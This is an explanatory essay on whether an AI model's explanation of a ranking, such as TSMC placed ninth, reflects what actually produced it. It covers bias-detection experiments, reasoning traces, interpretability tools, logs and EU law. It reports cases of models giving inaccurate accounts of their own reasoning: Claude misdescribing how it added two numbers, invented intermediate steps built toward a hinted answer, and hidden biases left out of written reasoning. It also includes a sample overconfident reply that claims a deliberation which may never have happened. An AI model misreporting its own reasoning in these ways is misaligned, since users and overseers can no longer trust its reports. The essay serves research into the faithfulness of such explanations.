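1. A language model reads 30 of the cases and suggests attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender or formal writing. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. For each attribute, the program writes two versions of a case that differ, as far as possible, only in that attribute.
3. The tested model reasons about each version and decides. The program repeats this on up to 2,500 cases and counts how many decisions flip in each direction.
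4. Another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions and checks whether it cites the attribute as a factor.

If an attribute had no effect, random flips would go about equally in both directions. The program reports an unmentioned influence when the flips lean significantly one way and no more than 30% of the reasoning cites the attribute. The size of the effect is

Δ = p(yes | attribute added) − p(yes | attribute removed or reversed)

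In one example, adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The debts and income were the same in both versions, but Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that the debt was too high in one version and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, Sonnet approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

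The reported effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the unmentioned effects of gender favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The program also found influences that the researchers hadn't specified. The two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't require Spanish.

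To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour certain attributes. The program found 85% of these biases and correctly flagged none of those the model was told to state openly. But it can't find an influence that no one suggests, and it treats a denial as a mention. If the reasoning calls an applicant's heritage irrelevant but heritage changes the decision anyway, the program doesn't report the bias, even though the false denial would leave a reader worse informed than no mention of heritage at all.

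Some of the smaller effects are uncertain, since a third of the reported influences have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The paired versions may also differ in more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, but the researchers accept that some flawed ones probably got through.

They suggest that the method could work on open-ended tasks with a different measure of the outcome. For a ranking, the measure could be a company's average place. An investigator could give a model ten company profiles, change the country where one firm has its headquarters, and compare the firm's average place over many runs. If moving the headquarters from the US to Taiwan lowered the firm by half a place on average and the traces mentioned only market value, the traces would be missing a factor that affected the ranking.

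### What a trace can show about TSMC's place

Suppose the trace behind the technology list gives a market value for each of ten companies, say $1.2 trillion for the eighth, $1.1 trillion for TSMC and $0.9 trillion for the tenth. The model then sorts the companies by value in the trace, and the final list has the same order. This is strong evidence for the explanation "by market capitalisation", even if the figures are out of date, because anyone can check that the order follows from them.

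The model might still have chosen the order first and then written figures to fit. An investigator can ask for the values in fresh conversations and see whether they match those in the trace. With an open model, she can also change TSMC's figure in the trace to $1.3 trillion and let the model continue. If TSMC moves up to eighth, the list depends on that figure. She can't run this second test on a ranking made from memory without a trace, because there is no figure to edit.

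A trace is much weaker evidence if it starts with the finished list and then says that market capitalisation is a sensible basis for it. The model named the criterion after writing the order, so this is effectively an explanation given afterwards, even though it appears before the answer. Lehmann and colleagues found that small models did much the same when they settled on an answer before producing any numbers.

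Many traces will fall in between, naming market capitalisation at the start but giving no figures. The investigator could replace "market capitalisation" with "revenue" and see whether the order changes. If it doesn't, the stated criterion probably had little effect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence test whether they represent the model's decision process and report the result.

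### Why running it again doesn't explain the first list

A user who got the ranking without a reasoning trace may ask the model to redo it and think step by step. The model then produces a new ranking, possibly by a different process. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Lanham's model by 15 points on algebra and lowered it by 5 on text completion, so it must have changed many answers. Reasoning can also change what influences a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points on hiring when models reasoned first. Earlier work on the same applications had found effects of 6 to 12 points, and had also found that reasoning shrinks such effects.

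If TSMC comes sixth the second time, the new trace can't explain why it was ninth the first time. If it comes ninth again, the trace may be a good account of the second list, but the model could still have based the first on familiarity with the names.

### What users of current assistants can see

The model may have written reasoning before the first list that the user never saw. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, its recent Claude models reason by default, though they may skip this for simple requests. The raw reasoning is never available. Developers can request a summary, but by default the current models return an empty field. Claude used to show more of its reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned it in full and that the Claude 4 models returned a summary.

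OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement in which developers can't see the raw reasoning but can request a summary. In one of the guide's sample responses, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a setting that returns summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". These guides cover the services that developers build on, and the maker of each chat product decides how much of a summary to show.

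Full reasoning traces are available mainly from models whose weights are public. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run its open models can return the complete reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't offer for the models it hosts. Some recent models write traces that are harder to monitor than those of earlier models, even when the full text is visible.

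A summary loses details that could show why the model chose its ranking. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary and says it keeps the key ideas. A single remark that the user seems to favour American firms might not count as a key idea, even if it moved TSMC down a place. A summary might also report that the model "compared companies by market value" without making clear whether it gave any figures or had already written the order. And nobody can cut or edit the original trace to test its effect on the ranking.

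Asking the assistant to reveal its reasoning in the chat doesn't solve this problem. Several current Claude models may refuse, and a reply that describes the reasoning is another self-explanation. The model also may not have access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI describes a multi-step conversation in which the system carries over the questions and answers but discards the reasoning. Anthropic's system, however, can restore earlier reasoning from an encrypted copy if the developer sends that copy back.

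## Reading the reasons from the network's internal activity

When a model ranks companies from memory, the prompt contains no market values for an investigator to edit, and many products hide the full reasoning trace. But if market values affected the list, they did so through the network's activations, which someone with access to the weights can record and change while the model writes.

To check the network's internal activity for the influence of market capitalisation, she would first look for a pattern of activations that rises and falls with the companies' market values. She would then need evidence that the network uses this pattern when it picks the next name. The best evidence would be that TSMC moves up the list when she raises the value that the pattern represents for it and changes nothing else.

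### Information that is present but unused

A common way to find a quantity inside a network is to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the quantity from the activations. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained probes on two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B as they added pairs of numbers. At each layer they fitted

log₂(x) ≈ w · h + b

where x is a number in the question, h is the list of activations at one token, and w and b are fitted weights. The estimates followed the true numbers closely at every layer, although fewer than half came within 1% of them. In the smaller Llama model, the probes could still read a number at every later token in the question.

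To find out whether a model used these values, the researchers used activation patching on Mistral-7B. The model answered a sum, such as 5678 + 1234, then answered it again with 9999 as the first number. They then copied the activations for a single token and layer from the second run into the first. Copying the activations for the first digit of 5678 changed the answer from 6,912 to 10,912, as though the first number were 9678. Copying those for the words around the numbers changed almost nothing, except at the last token, where the model seems to store its result.

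Zhu and colleagues conclude that the values at most positions are "memorized" rather than "used". They mapped where numbers were readable in one model and where they mattered in another, so the comparison is somewhat inexact. Still, it shows why reading TSMC's market value from the activations with a probe would reveal very little about why the model ranked the companies as it did. The model may have the figure but order the companies by something else, just as Lehmann's models made comparisons that contradicted figures they could supply.

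The probe could be detecting a company's fame rather than its market value, so an investigator would have to test it on famous companies with low market values and obscure companies with high ones.

### Tracing the path from prompt to answer

A researcher training a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method that needs no such guess. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, by drawing attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps between a prompt and an answer. Single neurons make poor units for such a map, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The method works like this:

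1. The researchers train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original's neurons using 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.
2. For a given prompt, they add correction terms wherever the replacement model and the original differ. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the network draws on.
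3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. This gives a graph in which the points are features and the lines are contributions.
4. They remove the weak contributions and group related features by hand.
5. They suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", so it had been using Texas as an intermediate step.

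The swap is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so for a ranking, it might show that information about Apple fed into the choice of which name to put first, but not why the network used that information and ignored something else.

A medical example more closely resembles ranking by an unstated criterion. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which one other symptom to check. Claude chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt did not name it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis. Similarly, suppressing a feature for market value could show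 whether that feature affects a list that does not mention market value.

#### The sum that Claude explained wrongly

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated a total of about 92. Another path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The network combined the two results and answered 95.

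When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same parallel paths, so Claude had not used the method it described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding.

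Nobody could have caught this error by checking the answer, because both methods give 95. The example is weaker evidence against "by market capitalisation" than it may seem, because Claude was wrong about the steps but right that it had added the two numbers, and the reply about TSMC doesn't describe any steps. The suggested cause of the error is more worrying, because a model could likewise learn from journalists' articles how to explain rankings.

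The method can also expose a false reasoning trace. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. That is weak evidence, because their tools miss much of what happens in the network. They found stronger evidence when they gave Claude a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

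#### How often it works and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, and they say this is difficult to quantify. They chose successful examples to publish, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. Almost every prompt they examined involved several mechanisms working in parallel.

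They report that, when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that understanding on the original model can take longer. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives an estimate of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. These estimates date from March 2025 and exclude the work of building the replacement model.

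### Turning activations into words

Some newer methods produce a word or sentence directly from the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, introduces one called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate a matrix J, which records how a small change in that layer's activations affects the network's final layer, for the current token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. They then compute

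p = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the list of activations at one token, norm rescales the result, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the ones these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

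The lens takes little compute to run, but market value would probably be hard to detect with it. It can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "market capitalisation" might appear as separate fragments or not at all. In a test that covered countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in activity the lens doesn't read or the lens reads them badly. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, models can also recall simple facts without the part of their activity that the lens reads. A ranking from memory may depend heavily on such recall.

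#### Two experiments on what the readout leaves open

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a concept can be readable in a model's internal activity without affecting its answer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and set four kinds of task. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four. Swapping the internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). After the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences.

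The model can't write Spanish without information about Spanish, so it must have used that information in some other form. Similarly, if an investigator changes one representation of TSMC's market value and the company stays ninth, the network may still have ranked it by market value, using a different representation.

In another experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same width. It broke its own lines in the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers instead asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

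So asking the model a question can make the lens show information that it did not show during the original task. If "market" and "value" appear in the readout while the model explains its list, they may appear because the user asked for a reason. To learn about the ranking, the investigator has to read the activations from when the model wrote TSMC's name and the names before it.

#### Training a model to describe activations

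A single word gives little information about how a concept is used. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to give fuller descriptions. They first used existing tools to find what activates a feature, or how changing an activation or removing part of the prompt affects an answer. Then they trained a copy of the model on tens of thousands of these results to describe the original model, which they left unchanged, and tested the copy on new cases.

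In one test, a model had to predict whether activation patching would change Qwen3-8B's answer and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 64% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. Llama 3.1 8B, after the same training, got 54% right when predicting the same Qwen model's answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training, and a smaller part came from using a copy of the model being explained.

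The researchers checked the descriptions of features in two ways. In the first, a language model compared each description with an existing label. In the second, a model used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the real activity. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features did well on the first check, with an average score of 0.76 out of 1. On the second, the correlation was only 0.45, about the same as the 0.43 for the existing labels.

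These descriptions can therefore be plausible but wrong, or at least badly incomplete. A feature labelled "companies with a high market value" might also respond to share prices, billionaires or any famous American firm. Even a perfect label would describe only when the feature is active, not whether it affects a ranking. Li and colleagues write that people must always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

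*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no existing labels. One model turns an activation into text, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards them when the rebuilt version is close to the original. A close match is evidence that the text carries real information, but the text is scored as a whole, so some details can still be false. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that free-text methods in general have an added risk of inventing content that isn't in the activations.

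### How a study of TSMC's place could run

These experiments covered sums, capitals, animals, languages and similar tasks with answers that a researcher could predict. None traced a model as it ranked companies, but researchers could apply the same tools to a disputed ranking.

TSMC's ninth place results from at least nine choices, because the model passed over TSMC eight times before naming it. An investigator would do better to start with one choice. She could ask the model whether TSMC or the eighth-place firm is the more important technology company, and continue only if it had a stable preference.

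Next, she would draw an attribution graph for the answer and look for features that might represent a criterion, such as market value, revenue, fame or being American. Many of the active features would be irrelevant because they would only represent that the question is about companies. She could run the Jacobian lens on the same text to find more candidates. At this stage she would have only hypotheses, and she should write down what each one predicts before testing it. Lindsey and colleagues likewise finalized their labels and groupings before measuring any effects.

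To test the role of market value, she needs to change how the network represents it. She could average the activations for a set of very valuable companies, subtract the average for equally famous but less valuable ones, and add the difference to the activations for TSMC. She would also need to check that the model then gives a higher figure when asked for TSMC's market value but still says that the company is Taiwanese. A random change of the same size would show how easily any disturbance alters the answer.

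She would build a similar change for fame, using companies of equal value, and compare the results over many pairs of firms:

| What makes TSMC win more often | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Raising its market value but not its fame | "By market capitalisation" is a good account of these choices |
| Raising its fame but not its market value | The explanation is probably wrong |
| Raising either one | The explanation is incomplete |
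| Raising neither | No conclusion, since the network may use another criterion or another representation of these two |

The case in the last row could be common. In the swap experiments with the Jacobian lens, most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

If market value passed the test on pairs, the investigator would make the same change while the model wrote the full list, and see whether TSMC rose above ninth. If it did, she would have shown that market value affects the order, but not why the model took "important" to mean "valuable". A graph might contain a path from one idea to the other, but she would have to look for it separately.

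If a quarter of graphs give a clear picture, getting ten clear ones takes about forty attempts. At one to two hours each, that is 40 to 80 hours of work before any testing. This estimate assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that rankings are no harder to analyse than the prompts Anthropic tried.

She would also need a model whose weights she can get. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular open models. Only Anthropic and those it gives access can do this work on the Claude model in a user's chat. An outsider could study an open model that gives the same list, but two models can put TSMC in the same place for different reasons.

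## Which explanations can be given at once, and what each is worth

A user who asks why TSMC is ninth expects an answer in seconds, while analyzing the model's internals to explain the ranking could take an expert weeks. The table lists the available explanations roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates that assume the necessary tools already exist.

| Explanation | When it is ready | What it supports | Main cost |
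|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Seconds | A guess about the criterion, worth testing | Nothing in the reply separates a right guess from a wrong one |
| Stored reasoning trace | At once, if the product kept it | What the model wrote before the list, including any figures | Often incomplete, and many products hide it |
| Linked sources | At once | Which pages the assistant cites, and the figures in them | The user has to read them, and they may not have affected the order |
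| Log of tool calls | At once | Which searches and programs ran, and what they returned | Covers nothing that the model did without a tool |
| Counterfactual tests | Minutes to hours | Whether a change to a supplied figure changes the order | A hundred or more extra answers |
| Surrogate rule | Hours to days | How the model weighs supplied criteria over many rankings | Many rankings to fit and check, and poor accuracy in close calls |
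| Internal analysis | Days to weeks | Whether the network's representation of market value affects the choice | Specialists, access to the weights and frequent failures |

### What a chatbot can offer straight away

A self-explanation has some use even if nobody has checked it, because it gives the user a criterion to accept or reject. If the assistant says it ranked companies by market capitalisation, the user can reply that she meant importance to the supply chain and ask for a new list, without knowing what produced the old one. But a journalist who suspects that the assistant marks down Taiwanese companies needs to know what produced the ranking, and the stated criterion is only a hypothesis about that.

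A stored trace is better evidence if it contains figures that lead to the order, though traces often omit factors that affected the answer.

Links are most useful for catching factual errors. A user who follows one may find that the market value for TSMC is two years old.

Unlike the other three explanations, the log of tool calls comes from the software that runs the tools, which records each search and program as it happens. The log therefore doesn't depend on the model describing itself correctly. If the assistant claims that it sorted the companies with a program but the log contains no program, the claim is false. An empty log also rules out the claim "I looked up today's market values", but it can't show how the model ordered the companies from memory.

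### What takes repeated runs or an expert

A chatbot could, in principle, run a counterfactual test while the user waits. The obstacle is the number of answers it needs. Suppose the prompt includes a table of market values, and TSMC ranks above a close rival in 30% of runs. After the investigator raises TSMC's value, it does so in 50%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, is

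SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of runs in each condition. With ten runs each, the standard error is 21 points, so a rise of 20 points means very little. With 50 runs each it is just under 10 points, and the rise is about twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. That makes 100 answers to test one change to one company. A service could run them at the same time and finish quickly, but it would pay for 100 answers to explain one.

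A developer could instead run such tests in advance and show the results on request. The assistant might then tell the user that, in tests on 500 lists, market value had more effect on this model's rankings of companies than revenue did. This would take no longer than a self-explanation and rest on much better evidence. But it would describe the model's rankings in general, and TSMC's ninth place could be an exception. The developer would also need to repeat the tests for each new model, and separately with web search, since Ross and Lo found that fitted rules changed when models had to search first.

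Internal analysis makes little sense for a single complaint, because each clear result takes days of expert work. It might be worth doing for a developer or regulator who has found a pattern across thousands of lists and wants to know whether, say, a company's nationality directly affects the choice.

### Making the stated criterion true in advance

All these methods try to recover a criterion after the model has written the list. An assistant with tools can avoid most of the difficulty by having a program set the order:

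1. The user or the model states the criterion and the companies to compare, before anyone fetches figures.
2. The assistant fetches a figure for each company and records its source and date.
3. A short program sorts the companies by that figure.
4. The software keeps the criterion, the figures, the program and its output in a log.

"I ranked them by market capitalisation" is then true by construction, provided the user sees the sorted list. The program had no access to the companies' fame or the model's impressions of them, so these could not have affected the sorting, though they may have affected what went into the program.

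Choosing the criterion before fetching any tables makes it harder for the model to pick whichever column supports the ranking it was already likely to give. But the model learned rough market values in training, so it may still be able to predict who will rank highest under a given criterion.

The assistant can also use the log to calculate quickly, without running the model again, exactly what would have changed the result. Suppose the log lists the eighth company at $1.2 trillion, TSMC at $1.1 trillion and the tenth at $0.9 trillion. TSMC's market value would have needed to be just over 9% higher for it to come eighth, or more than 18% lower for it to fall to tenth.

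The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that an explanation of this kind may be enough for a credit score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, that information suggested she was creditworthy, the opposite of the assessment's result.

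The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like hers, they thought it might be enough to tell her how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had gone further and asked for the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. A sorted ranking is easy to check this way, because anyone with the log can run the program on the same figures, but if a model wrote the list from memory, there is no rule to disclose.

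#### What the sort leaves unexplained

The log still doesn't show why the model chose market value. The assistant can fix this by asking the user which measure she wants, but she then has to answer an extra question.

The choice of candidates can affect a ranking as much as the criterion does. Taking the names from an official category relies less on the model's memory but adopts someone else's definition. The classification that S&P and MSCI use for their stock indices puts Alphabet and Meta under communication services and Amazon among consumer companies, so a list restricted to the information technology sector would leave out all three. If they had all ranked above TSMC, TSMC would rise from ninth to sixth without any change in its market value.

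A program can also sort correctly and still produce a wrong ranking if its figures are wrong. TSMC's shares trade in Taiwan, while investors in New York buy depositary receipts that each represent five shares. An assistant that multiplied the New York price by the number of Taiwanese shares would value the company at five times its actual market value, or $5.5 trillion in the example, which would probably put it at or near the top. Someone could still find the mistake by checking the log.

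The last risk comes after the sort, because the model usually reads the program's output and writes the reply itself, token by token. It can drop a company or swap two, and it may also add a reason for TSMC's place that has nothing to do with the program. The developer can have the software insert the sorted list directly, or compare the order in the reply with the order in the log and flag any difference.

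This design doesn't work for some rankings because nobody publishes suitable figures. For example, Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT which places had better vibes. An assistant could sort cities by the number of music venues, but it should tell the user that this answers a narrower question.

### Two replies to the user

Suppose that the assistant had no tools when it produced the original list, and the user now objects to TSMC's place. A reply that claims too much might read:

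> I ranked the companies by market capitalisation. I considered TSMC's central role in chipmaking but gave more weight to market value, which is the most objective measure of importance. TSMC is ninth because eight other technology companies are worth more.

The first and last sentences present a possible criterion as a known cause. The second describes a deliberation that may never have happened and defends the criterion in passing.

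A more careful reply might read:

> I wrote this list from memory and have no record of comparing figures. As far as I recall, the order is close to a ranking by market capitalisation, but I can't tell whether that is why I put TSMC ninth. A list of the companies people write about most might look much the same. If you mean the companies that would be hardest to replace, TSMC probably belongs near the top. I can look up current market values and sort by them, or rank the companies by how many others depend on them.

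This reply separates the criterion that fits the ranking from what is known about the cause. "I have no record of comparing figures" is safer than "I didn't compare figures" because the model may have written a reasoning trace that the product then deleted. The reply includes "as far as I can recall" because the model hasn't looked anything up, and the ranking might not match market value well.

"I can't tell" is the sentence most likely to become outdated. Researchers have trained models to report their own preferences with some accuracy. A developer who had tested that ability on rankings made from memory could let the model claim more, but no such test supports doing so for an ordinary chatbot.

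The careful reply isn't evidence of self-knowledge either, because a developer could have the software print nearly the same words whenever the log is empty, and they would be just as true. If the assistant had sorted the companies with a program, those words would be false. The assistant should then give the date of the figures, name the criterion and admit only to the gaps that remain.

### What developers ask of their models

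The overconfident reply falls short of what developers publicly ask of their models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The careful reply expresses uncertainty and gives users the information they need to make their own decisions, which are two of the several ways the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists for an assistant to limit the harm from its mistakes.

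Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that aims to hold its Claude models to high standards of honesty. A passage quoted in the commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* says that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". An explanation of a ranking makes claims about both the model and the world.

A rule about honesty is easier to apply to claims about the world than to a model's claims about itself. A model can look up a market value, but it may have no way to look up the cause of its own answer, and no instruction will supply that information. A developer can still reasonably ask that the model's confidence match the evidence. This is an aim that the model may not always meet, since Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document.

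OpenAI's method for checking its models shows the limits of judging explanations from the conversation alone. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI gives an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, the Model Spec, a conversation and a rubric for that case, and the grader scores the reply from 1 to 7. To check a rubric, OpenAI writes sample replies, has people label them as compliant or not, and compares those labels with the grader's results.

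Such a grader could mark down the overconfident reply for false certainty, but it couldn't determine from the transcript whether market value had produced the order. The rationale the grader writes for each score is also a self-explanation.

### Whether explanations help users catch errors

The overconfident reply is shorter and more satisfying, and people may well trust it more. Two experimental papers from 2025 suggest this kind of trust is often misplaced.

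*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with the model's own confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

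In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations led people to rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

The finding about contradictions points to a drawback of making explanations more polished. Readers can take a muddled rationale as a sign that something may be wrong, and a more fluent model gives them fewer such signs even when its answer is no better.

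Both papers used questions with right answers, which a ranking by importance doesn't have, so a user could catch fewer kinds of error, such as an outdated figure or a criterion that doesn't fit the order. She might also conclude from "by market capitalisation" that the assistant follows a neutral rule, and so trust its next list of universities or safe cities. Neither experiment tested for this effect. Mayne and colleagues got more encouraging results, finding that explanations improved predictions of a model's answers, but language models made those predictions, so the results don't show that people would benefit as much.

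The work by Steyvers and colleagues supports the careful reply only if the doubt that reply expresses varies with the evidence. If an assistant attached the same disclaimer to every ranking, including those it had sorted with a program, the disclaimer would not help users decide which rankings to check.

### Whether the law requires an explanation

None of the main EU rules on explanations clearly covers an ordinary chatbot ranking. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters behind their rankings, but not to disclose their algorithms. A chatbot that answers without searching the web seems to fall outside the regulation's definition of a search engine. One that does search might be covered, but its provider would have to give the public only a general description, not a reason for TSMC's place. The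 Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that EU governments want to repeal parts of the regulation and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, proposed keeping the article on ranking. Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The credit-scoring judgment concerns automated decisions made about a person using their personal data. An employer who rejected job applicants because of a chatbot's ranking might have to give them an explanation under one of these rules, but a user who asked for a list of technology companies could not demand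 one.
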